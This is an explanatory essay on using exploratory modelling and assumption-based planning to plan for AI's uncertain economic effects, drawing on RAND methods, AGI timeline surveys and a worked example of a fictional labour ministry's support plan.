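# Exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning for the future of AI

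## Forecasts, scenarios and exploratory models

Exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning are methods for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict well. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit policy research institute, developed both for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The methods are relevant to AI because governments and firms are making plans whose success depends on how fast AI improves and how it affects the economy, and experts disagree about both.

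Analysts use assumption-based planning to identify which assumptions of an existing plan could fail, while in exploratory modelling they run a computer model under many sets of assumptions to see what follows from each. Robust Decision Making, which RAND uses in water, energy and coastal planning, combines the two. Analysts run a plan through many modelled futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a plan that does well in more of those futures.

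Both methods still involve forecasting. But people use the word "forecast" for several different things, and what a planner can do with a forecast depends on which kind it is.

### One question in four forms

The US labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with a proven record and members of the public, what the rate would be at the start of 2030. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median answers and the scenario the researchers gave them provide an example of each form.

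| Form | What it is | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | A single best estimate of a future quantity or date | 61.0% |
| Probabilistic forecast | A probability, or a spread of probabilities, attached to future outcomes | A 10% chance of a rate below 57.3%, and a 10% chance of one above 65.0% |
| Conditional forecast | A forecast of one thing on the supposition that another happens | 59.3%, if AI progress is "rapid" |
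| Scenario | An internally consistent description of one possible future, put forward without a claim that it is the likeliest | By 2030 AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory |

(For the conditional forecast, one chart in the paper has 59.1%, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers. The gap is too small to matter here.)

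The economists' point forecast is that participation will probably fall by a point or two. Their probabilistic forecast also includes a one-in-ten chance of a fall of more than five points, which is more useful to know when budgeting for people without work.

The economists' median conditional forecasts were 61.5% if AI progress is slow and 59.3% if it is rapid. This 2.2-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of AI itself because, as Karger and colleagues point out, a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too.

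The scenario describes what AI systems can do and doesn't include a participation rate. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. A scenario becomes part of a forecast only when someone attaches a number to it. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance of being the closest match to reality in 2030, and they also forecast participation assuming that it would be.

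The forms fit together arithmetically. Weight each conditional forecast by the average probability of its scenario (38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate, 14.0% for rapid) and the sum should land near the unconditional point forecast:

$$0.386 \times 61.5 + 0.474 \times 60.7 + 0.140 \times 59.3 \approx 60.8$$

The result is within 0.2 percentage points of 61.0%, which is about as close as one can expect, since medians do not have to add up exactly. So a single figure like 61.0% combines a view of how fast AI will progress with a view of how the economy will respond.

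Views about how likely a scenario is can also change separately from views about what would happen in it. A different panel answered the same questions in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but forecast nearly the same participation rate if it happened (59.7% compared with 59.3%). Because the panels differed in membership as well as date, this is weak evidence about how opinion changed. Still, the new figures would have been a reason to review plans that relied on the scenario's probability, but not plans that relied on the conditional forecast.

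### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. A fire insurer does not usually face deep uncertainty. It cannot tell which houses will burn, but it has good records of how many do, and its actuaries mostly agree on how to use them.

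Karger and colleagues split the variance in economists' and AI experts' combined forecasts of the 2050 labour force participation rate into three parts. About 51% comes from people giving different answers about the same scenario, about 45% from each person's own uncertainty within a scenario, and only about 4% from the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two. Most of the spread would therefore remain even if everyone knew whether AI progress would be rapid. These experts disagree mainly about how an economy responds to very capable AI. This is a disagreement about how the system works, so AI's effect on work is a suitable subject for exploratory modelling.

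For 2030, by contrast, 84% of the variance is individual experts' uncertainty within a scenario, and only 14% is disagreement between experts about the same scenario. The experts are unsure about 2030 in roughly the same way. Their 2050 forecasts rest on different views of the economy, which makes the case for calling the uncertainty deep much stronger.

People can give probabilities even under deep uncertainty, as all of these respondents did when the researchers asked. But they based their probabilities on conflicting accounts of how things work, and perhaps none of them would defend the average as a forecast.

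### Models that predict and models that explore

People at RAND who studied war argued about what use a computer model is under such conditions long before anyone asked the question about AI.

In the early 1980s RAND worked extensively on computer simulations of combat, meant to inform decisions about weapons and strategy. Computers had become fast enough to simulate whole campaigns in fine detail. Some of RAND's staff thought this was a large advance, while others distrusted the results. In April 1982 Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands, and a few days later a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. The sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces each side would have and the long voyage left time for the analysis.

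The modellers declined, replying that their simulations were meant to provide "insight", not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND white paper written in 1990 and updated in 1991, Davis and Blumenthal accused the US Defense Department of relying increasingly on combat models while paying too little attention to whether their contents were sound. They wanted analysts to treat models less as "answer machines" and more as a way to set out what people know and explore what they do not. Their main remedy, however, was to strengthen the models' foundations through a new office that would sponsor the historical research, experiments and model comparisons that a proper military science would need.

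In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), Hodges called a model bad if data contradict it, if some part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is conjecture that no data support or refute. He put most combat models in that class. Such a model, he argued, gives insight only into the assertions its builders put in, not into the real situation. This largely concedes the sceptics' point, but Hodges also found legitimate uses for bad models. For example, in JANUS, an Army combat simulation, a proposed weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so the simulated battle favours the weapon more than a real one would. If the weapon does poorly even there, the Army has grounds to reject it. Success in JANUS would not show that the weapon was worth buying, however, and the argument works only if somebody knows which way the model errs.

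Bankes (1992) gave the more general answer in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, which begins with a made-up story. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the "penultimate" combat simulation, meant to make nearly all others unnecessary. The wisest experts define it and a highly skilled team programs it. It grows to several million lines of code, and each run needs hundreds of thousands of input values, so the operators can manage only a few runs. Advocates of weapons that perform badly in the simulation complain that it leaves out crucial details. The programmers keep revising it, but eventually everyone abandons it and starts work on its successor.

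Bankes thought the real problem with combat models was that experiments could not check their predictions, not that the models were too large. Engineers had used primitive tools to write very large programs that successfully simulated wind tunnels and nuclear explosions, but experiments could check those predictions. Nobody can stage a third world war several times to test a combat model.

From this he drew a distinction between two kinds of model:

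- A consolidative model gathers known facts and, once validated, stands in for the real system. An engineer who trusts the simulated wind tunnel can test a wing in it.
- An exploratory model is one that analysts run under many assumptions to learn what follows from each, treating no run as a prediction.

In 1992 Bankes used the word "predictive" for the models that later writers call "consolidative". The idea of consolidating knowledge into a package comes from his 1993 article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*. The same program can be a consolidative or an exploratory model, depending on whether anyone has been able to validate it and how the analyst uses the output.

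Using models for exploration rather than prediction changes how they are built and what they produce. If no single model can be treated as the true one, there is no reason to build one giant model, and several small ones based on rival theories will often work better. Sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies the inputs to see how much the outputs change, becomes the main result instead of a task left to the end of the project. The final product is an argument about what follows from given assumptions, and a model run may supply one step in it. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which holds the details of an argument but gives no reason to believe it.

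Hodges's point still holds. A run gives information about the model, as Bankes himself insisted, and analysts can never try every plausible set of assumptions. If they conclude that a plan could fail because it failed in some runs, they are also claiming that the assumptions behind those runs could hold in reality, and evidence for that has to come from outside the model.

Britain won the Falklands War but lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective anti-ship missile attack. An analyst using an exploratory model beforehand could have varied the missiles' effectiveness from low to high and looked for the level at which a given plan for the fleet began to fail. The runs would not have predicted the hit, but they might have helped the British decide which ships to bring and where to keep them.

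### Two orders of work

In an invented case, a labour ministry has a six-year plan to support workers displaced by AI, sized for 4% of the workforce being out of work at once. Some officials want to double the plan's size, and the ministry needs a way to decide whether to do so.

The traditional approach, which critics call "predict-then-act", is to agree on probabilities before choosing a plan. The ministry's analysts list the possible futures and agree on a probability $p_j$ for each future $j$. They estimate $u_{ij}$, the value of plan $i$ in that future, and pick the plan with the largest expected value, $\sum_j p_j u_{ij}$. Suppose that doubling the plan costs 3 units of money whether or not anyone needs the extra places, and prevents 10 units of harm if more than 4% are out of work. Doubling then has the higher expected value if the probability of exceeding 4% is above 30%. An official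 who puts that probability at 10% will keep the plan as it is, while a colleague who puts it at 50% will double it. Under deep uncertainty neither has a decisive way to persuade the other, and anyone who dislikes the resulting policy can attack the forecast without discussing the policy.

The other order is to start from the plan and look for conditions under which it fails. Even a one-line model helps. If displacement runs at a steady pace, the share of the workforce out of work is the share displaced each year multiplied by the number of years each person stays out. If 4% lose their jobs each year and take a year to find new ones, 4% are out of work at any time, which is the most the plan can handle. If they take eighteen months, the figure is 6% and the plan fails, even though AI progress is unchanged. If AI displaces twice as many people but each finds work within four months, the figure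 is below 3% and the plan works.

The two officials can accept all these results even if they still disagree about probabilities. They also now know that the plan depends as much on how long people take to find work as on how fast AI displaces them, which they would not have learned from any forecast of AI capabilities.

The ministry now knows that its plan fails if re-employment is slow, but it must still decide whether slow re-employment is likely enough to be worth paying to guard against. For this, officials only need to know whether the probability is above or below roughly 30%, and they may be able to agree on that even if they disagree about its exact value.

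Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more strongly for the second order, claiming that under deep uncertainty, methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert is one of the developers of Robust Decision Making, so he is not a neutral judge. In climate research, where people have argued about this for years, some scientists reply that when experts decline to give probabilities, non-experts supply worse ones of their own. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making sometimes take a middle course and test a plan against several rival sets of probabilities, to see how much people's beliefs would have to differ before they should prefer different plans.

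## When a forecast is enough and when it is not

The officials in the fictional labour ministry disagree about a probability. If they had a figure they all trusted, they could choose a plan. Many people now publish AI forecasts, with central dates ranging from 2027 to the 2050s. Some decisions would be the same whichever forecast is right, so the spread alone is not a reason to give up on forecasts.

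### Who forecasts AI, and how

Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most of the work people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. The authors directed language models to write most of the prose and checked the result. They don't present it as a systematic review.

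The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask people. In a survey, researchers question a large group of experts once. In a panel, they return to the same people regularly, so a shift in the answers is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that different people answered. On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast, and the site scores it once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, people bet on outcomes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the event's probability at about 30%.

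Other forecasters build models. The most influential is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which starts by estimating how much computation it might take to train an AGI. It bases these estimates on biology, for example on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. It then projects when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets will make such training affordable.

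Trend extrapolation can forecast AI capabilities without a theory of the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they would take a human professional, and estimates the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR estimated it at nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. At the 2019–2025 rate, agents would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, in about September 2027.

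Sarma and colleagues say that computer scientists currently dominate this work. Computer scientists and AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast effects on output and jobs, as Karger and colleagues asked them to. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The ministry needs forecasts of economic effects, but most published dates are for when a capability will first exist.

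### How the estimates have moved

| When | Who answered | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus users | An AI system meets the site's own, fairly low, bar for AGI | About 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
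| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

The 2047 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. It is their estimate of when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted them. The estimate moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next year alone, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. People still quote 2047, though it reflects what researchers believed three years ago.

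The forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely it was that all tasks could be automated by given years, and asked the other half in what years given probabilities would be reached. The first group put even odds 34 years away and the second put them 17 years away. The published figure weights the two equally. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for even odds was 2116.

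The panel's date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel is broader than the survey and includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that they will. Multiplying by that 80% gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the assumption the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

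These are also forecasts of the panel's opinion. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, a reader objected that the institute had reported this answer as a probability, and the institute changed its wording.

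The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has changed its dates several times. In late 2025, one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reports a shift to earlier dates. His median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

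METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as their main new evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people, along with the views of many sceptics.

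The institute's panel answered six months before METR's estimate, so timing may explain part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. But a government that had based its plan on Kokotajlo's dates would have had to rewrite it repeatedly in little more than a year.

### What is wrong with the forecasts

Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI happens at most once and people don't agree that it has happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on AGI. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

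Some shorter forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This doesn't justify a planner bringing every date forward. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

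Definitions also shift from one forecast to the next, and sometimes within a single document. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at most desk work for no more than five times the cost. A footnote instead compares AI with top human performance and doesn't mention cost. Sarma and colleagues warn about this problem, but at one point they misstate the 2023 survey's milestone as doing most professions as well as a typical human. The survey's actual milestone, doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, is a much higher bar.

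The models have a different weakness. One person or a small team usually builds each one, and Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested the influential ones. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can shift the Biological Anchors forecast by decades. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". That method used METR's task lengths to predict when coding would be automated, but they could not say what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

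Sarma and colleagues still put some trust in the general move towards earlier dates, because surveys, markets and models all show it. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read the same news and each other's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters' shared social networks can produce shared errors, and they rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as the least reliable signals.

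### When the probability matters to a decision

A hedge is something done now to prepare for a bad event. Suppose it costs $c$ whether or not the event happens, and averts a loss $L$ if it does. If the event has probability $p$, the hedge averts an expected loss of $pL$, so it pays when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

The ministry's 30% threshold for doubling its plan came from the same sum, with a cost of 3 and a loss of 10.

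Suppose the ministry also worries about a sudden wave of layoffs that would overload its payment system and leave people without income for months, a loss of 50 units. A basic backup system costs 2 units, so the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. If the only workable backup costs 10 units, the threshold is 20%. Three forecasters put the chance of such a wave at 5%, 15% and 50%.

| Probability of the wave | Expected loss averted | Net gain if the backup costs 2 | Net gain if it costs 10 |
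|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | +0.5 | −7.5 |
| 15% | 7.5 | +5.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 25 | +23 | +15 |

If the backup costs 2, all three should buy it, and the ministry would waste time by asking them to settle their differences first. If it costs 10, only the third should buy it. Their disagreement then affects the decision, so it is worth paying for evidence that could move someone's estimate across the 20% threshold.

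The answer depends on how accurate the estimates of $c$ and $L$ are. If the backup works half as well as promised, it averts a loss of 25, the threshold rises to 8%, and the forecaster who puts the probability at 5% should no longer buy it. The ministry should therefore test a range of losses as well as a range of probabilities.

It must also use the probability of the loss, which is not the probability of AGI. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give at least 35% for a roughly comparable milestone before 2028. Suppose AGI would have a one-in-four chance of causing the wave of layoffs. The probability of the loss is then 5% on the panel's figures and about 9% or more on those of Lifland and colleagues, and the cheap backup passes on both. If the chance is one in ten, the probabilities are 2% and 3.5–6.5%, and the backup may not pass on either.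 The decision then depends on how the economy would respond to AGI, which a forecast of AGI's arrival date does not cover.

The test works badly for enormous losses. If someone puts $L$ at 50,000, the threshold for a 2-unit hedge falls to 0.004%, and no forecaster can tell whether a probability is above or below that. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Including in $c$ the good the money could have done elsewhere is a partial safeguard.

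### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat a probability as the strength of a person's belief, object to any method that sets probabilities aside. A ministry that turns down the 2-unit backup is acting as if the chance of the wave were below 4%, even if nobody there has named a figure. It would do better to name one, so that others can criticise it and later score it.

Unstated beliefs can also contradict each other, and acting on them can then lose money. An official might be willing to pay 6 units for a ticket worth 10 if the wave comes, and another 6 for a ticket worth 10 if it doesn't. The official would then pay 12 units to receive 10 for certain. Nobody whose probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 100% would buy both tickets at those prices.

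This is a good argument against pretending to have no beliefs, but it doesn't show that a planner needs a precise probability for everything. Buying the 2-unit backup implies only a belief that the chance is above the break-even figure of 4%, so an official who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can sign the same order.

Break-even figures are less useful for choices with many options. Suppose the ministry is deciding how many places its plan should have. Each place costs 3 units, and each person turned away suffers 10 units of harm. The ministry should keep adding places until the chance that someone will need the next one falls to 30%. To find that point, it needs to know much of the probability distribution for demand, and officials who estimate different distributions will choose different numbers of places.

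A second reply is to state a set of distributions instead of a single one. An official who thinks the chance of the wave is between 5% and 50% would pay at most 0.5 units for the first ticket and at most 5 for the second. The two tickets together return a certain 10 units for at most 5.5, so using a range does not expose the official to a sure loss.

A set of distributions may not settle a decision, as with the 10-unit backup, where the range extends from below the 20% threshold to above it. A cautious rule is to act on the worst distribution in the set, but then the most pessimistic forecaster always decides. Bayesians can fairly object that choosing this rule is no easier to defend than choosing a probability.

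The third reply concerns what the probability is conditional on. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. A policy that would lower the probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is worth its cost when $(p_0 - p_1)L > c$. With a cost $c$ of 2 and a loss $L$ of 50, it has to lower the probability by more than four percentage points. Someone who expects it to lower the chance from 15% to 10% should therefore support it, but not someone who puts the chance at 50% with or without the policy.

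Planners should ask for a forecast under each policy they are considering. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a government considering one can use it only to estimate what happens if it does nothing. Most Bayesians would agree, since their theory compares actions by their consequences, so this is a criticism of the forecasts people usually publish rather than of Bayesian theory.

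The remaining dispute is over how far to trust a stated probability near a threshold. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by that much. Anyone who had used the model's figure to decide on a hedge that was worthwhile only if the chance was at least 4% would have rejected it.

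Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the forecasters themselves took this one as a sign that the model was wrong. A Bayesian would say that the user should have allowed for that possibility beforehand. Suppose the model says 3%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is 30%. The combined probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.30 \approx 5.7\%,$$

which is above the threshold. This is the right correction in principle, but the one-in-ten is a guess and it settles the matter. When a guess of this kind decides the answer, the ministry learns more by looking for the ways in which its plan could fail than by refining the figure.

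### Where plain forecasting is the better tool

By contrast, a forecast is enough to plan for next quarter's benefit claims. The ministry has years of records, nobody disputes how to read them, and it will know within months whether the forecast was right. It should forecast the number of claims, add a margin and hire staff to match. Running a model under many sets of assumptions would cost more and probably lead to the same number of staff.

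Some questions about AI are nearly as tractable. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so the experts seem to have been too cautious. But the question had a clear answer and a near date, and people can use such questions to find out which forecasters to trust.

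Prediction markets and crowd platforms react faster than annual surveys, and Sarma and colleagues report that they have good records on short-term, well-specified questions. They are weaker on distant questions, where bettors must tie up their money for decades and a few wealthy traders can move a thinly traded market. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, which showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do substantially better than the rest. Sarma and colleagues want similar tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

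Forecasts of that length are useful even to a ministry that doesn't trust any date for AGI. If its backup payment system takes a year to build, the ministry only needs a decent forecast of whether layoffs in the next year or so could overwhelm the present system, and it can ask for a new forecast every few months.

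## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Planners can use assumption-based planning without a computer model. Dewar (2002) recounts in *Assumption-Based Planning* that he and his RAND colleague Morlie Levin devised the method in 1987 for Army 21, a US Army exercise to work out how it should fight 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a most likely future and planning for that. In 1989 the Berlin Wall fell, and even the Army's short-term plans were based on a future that would no longer happen.

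An earlier RAND report with the same title, by Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), divides the method into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody has written down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would make the plan fail or need major change. It is vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it within the life of the plan.
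3. Choose signposts, which are observable events or thresholds showing that a vulnerable assumption is weakening or broken.
4. Devise shaping actions, which are things to do now to influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Devise hedging actions, which are things to do now to prepare for its failure.

Planners can work on the last three steps in any order, or stop after the second if they only want a list of weak points.

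### Listing the assumptions

Suppose the labour ministry's plan pays displaced workers an income and retrains them for up to a year, with room for 4% of the workforce at once. Workers must show a layoff notice from an employer to join. A payroll tax covers the cost. The ministry has written down two assumptions: that no more than 4% of the workforce will be out of work at once, and that people will find new work within a year.

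An assumption here means any assertion about the future that the plan depends on, however certain it seems. Dewar and colleagues left truth out of the definition because they thought the most dangerous assumptions were judgements that an organisation had come to treat as facts.

To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking at the plan's choices. An army's promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, since every army wants them. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more, because somebody must have had a reason for it. The ministry chose to ask for a layoff notice, so its officials must expect employers to lay people off when AI eliminates jobs, though nobody wrote this down.

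In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed used a more mechanical technique. They split an Army document into statements about the world and statements about what the Army would do, mostly by searching for the word "will", which occurred more than 470 times. Then they tried to use "therefore" to link each statement about the world to an action. An action that follows from none of these statements usually rests on an unstated assumption. For example, the document called for better ways to stop soldiers from killing their own side but gave no reason. The team inferred two assumptions, that troops would find it harder to tell friend from foe and that the public would tolerate fewer such deaths.

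Dewar also suggests showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tends to prompt someone to add another. A recent graduate reading the ministry's list might point out that graduates who never got a job have no layoff notice to show.

Some assumptions arise only from the plan itself. In one of Dewar's examples, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. It now depends on stable interest rates, which it may not have thought about when it studied the competitor. The ministry's plan similarly depends on how many people are on payrolls, because the ministry chose a payroll tax. If AI reduces that number, the tax will raise less money when more is needed.

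Other assumptions were once explicit but are now left unstated in standard procedure. For example, the ministry may have copied its layoff-notice rule from an old scheme for factory closures, where the rule made sense.

### Choosing the ones that matter

To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, planners suppose that it is false and ask what they would have to change. For example, the US Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily to prepare for it, but this assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have fought in much the same way alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army's whole approach depended on them.

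Planners test whether an assumption is vulnerable by looking for plausible events that would overturn it before the plan ends, which for the ministry means within six years. They have to keep asking what could happen, because experts tend to slip into predicting what will happen. Knowing the organisation well helps planners list assumptions but can make it harder to think of events that would overturn them. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the Swiss watchmakers, who made the first digital watch and dismissed it as a curiosity.

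The ministry's assumption about layoffs is load-bearing because its entry rule excludes everyone who lacks a notice. Recent US evidence suggests that the assumption is also vulnerable. In November 2026 two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs. Actual white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which can happen without layoffs if employers don't replace people who leave.

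The gap amounts to almost 1% of all US jobs, yet a ministry that counted layoffs would have missed it. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that in June, claims for jobless benefits were historically low and unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment rate includes graduates who are looking for work, but they are a small part of the workforce. Benefit claims mostly leave them out, since in the US people with no work history usually cannot claim.

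It is less clear that AI caused the gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that office employment began to shrink long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale.

Comparisons between groups are better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy had hardly changed. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This evidence is not conclusive, because interest rates could have hurt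 the same industries more than others.

But the second step requires only that the failure be plausible, and this evidence is more than enough to show that. The ministry can't use it to work out how many extra people to plan for, because some of the people whom offices didn't hire presumably found jobs elsewhere. The rest of the US economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell.

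### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost is unambiguous, hard to fake and early enough to be useful. "AI is hurting graduates" is too ambiguous, since people could argue about it for years. The ministry could instead count how many people start their first job in industries that use AI heavily. The signpost would be two consecutive quarters in which that number is at least 10% below its average for the previous three years, with no similar fall in other industries. Comparing industries helps rule out an ordinary recession as the cause, though not perfectly.

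Dewar and colleagues warned about enemies who send false messages, but false signals can mislead the ministry too. Job postings are easy to count, but they cost employers little, and some employers leave them up with no intention of hiring. Payroll-tax records are more reliable, because an employer who invents a worker has to pay tax on the wages. Officials can also manipulate a signpost by changing its definition. The ministry should therefore decide in advance which industries count as heavy users of AI, and let the national statistics office do the counting.

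Timing is often the hardest part. To check whether people are finding work within a year, the ministry might track how long its successful participants took. But that figure leaves out everyone who is still looking, so it can stay low while more and more people get stuck. A better measure is the share of each intake still out of work after six months. If people find jobs at a steady rate and take $T$ months on average, the share still looking after $t$ months is

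$$e^{-t/T}.$$

About 61% are still looking after six months if the average search lasts twelve months, and about 72% are if it lasts eighteen. A signpost at two-thirds would therefore distinguish between the two averages a year or more before most of the slow cases had ended.

One assumption may need several signposts, and some can be cheaper than others. The ministry could track job postings every week, despite their faults, and pay for a survey of employers only if postings fell sharply.

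### Acting before the assumption fails

Dewar explains shaping and hedging with the example of someone who needs their unreliable car for a dinner on Friday. Having the car repaired is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour today whether their car would be available on Friday is a hedging action because it makes a breakdown matter less.

For the layoff assumption, a shaping action would be to pay part of the wages of first-time employees, so that employers keep hiring them. Hedging actions take more imagination. Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a vivid description of a world in which the assumption has already failed, then working out how the organisation would respond. In the ministry's version of that world, layoffs are rare, but its offices are full of graduates who have no layoff notice. Its staff have no legal power to admit them, no previous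 wage on which to base a payment, and no courses for people who have never worked. The ministry can hedge now by drafting a new entry rule and testing the payment software.

Paying the graduates is not itself a hedging action in Dewar's sense, because it would begin only after the assumption had failed, though some later accounts use the term for this kind of response. The difference matters because a ministry that only decides what it would do in an emergency has not hedged if the response takes two years to set up.

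Not every action has to start at once. The latest safe starting date is the earliest plausible date of failure minus the time the action takes. In an example from the 1993 report, an assumption is safe for 25 years and the hedge against its failure takes eight, so the organisation can wait 17 years. When nobody knows the date of failure, what matters is how much warning the signposts give. Suppose that the ministry's hiring signpost would give six months' warning before large numbers of graduates needed help. Renting classrooms takes three months and can wait for the signpost. Changing the law takes eighteen months, so that has to start now. If an assumption could fail with no warning at all, the only actions that can wait are those the ministry could complete quickly afterwards. (Adaptive strategies go further and fix in advance which later step each signpost will set off.)

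Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who faces a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. If the ministry announced generous support for unemployed graduates, employers might feel less pressure to hire them. In such cases, Dewar and colleagues suggest hedging in secret or waiting to hedge until the shaping actions are clearly failing.

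The table takes the ministry's five main assumptions through all the steps.

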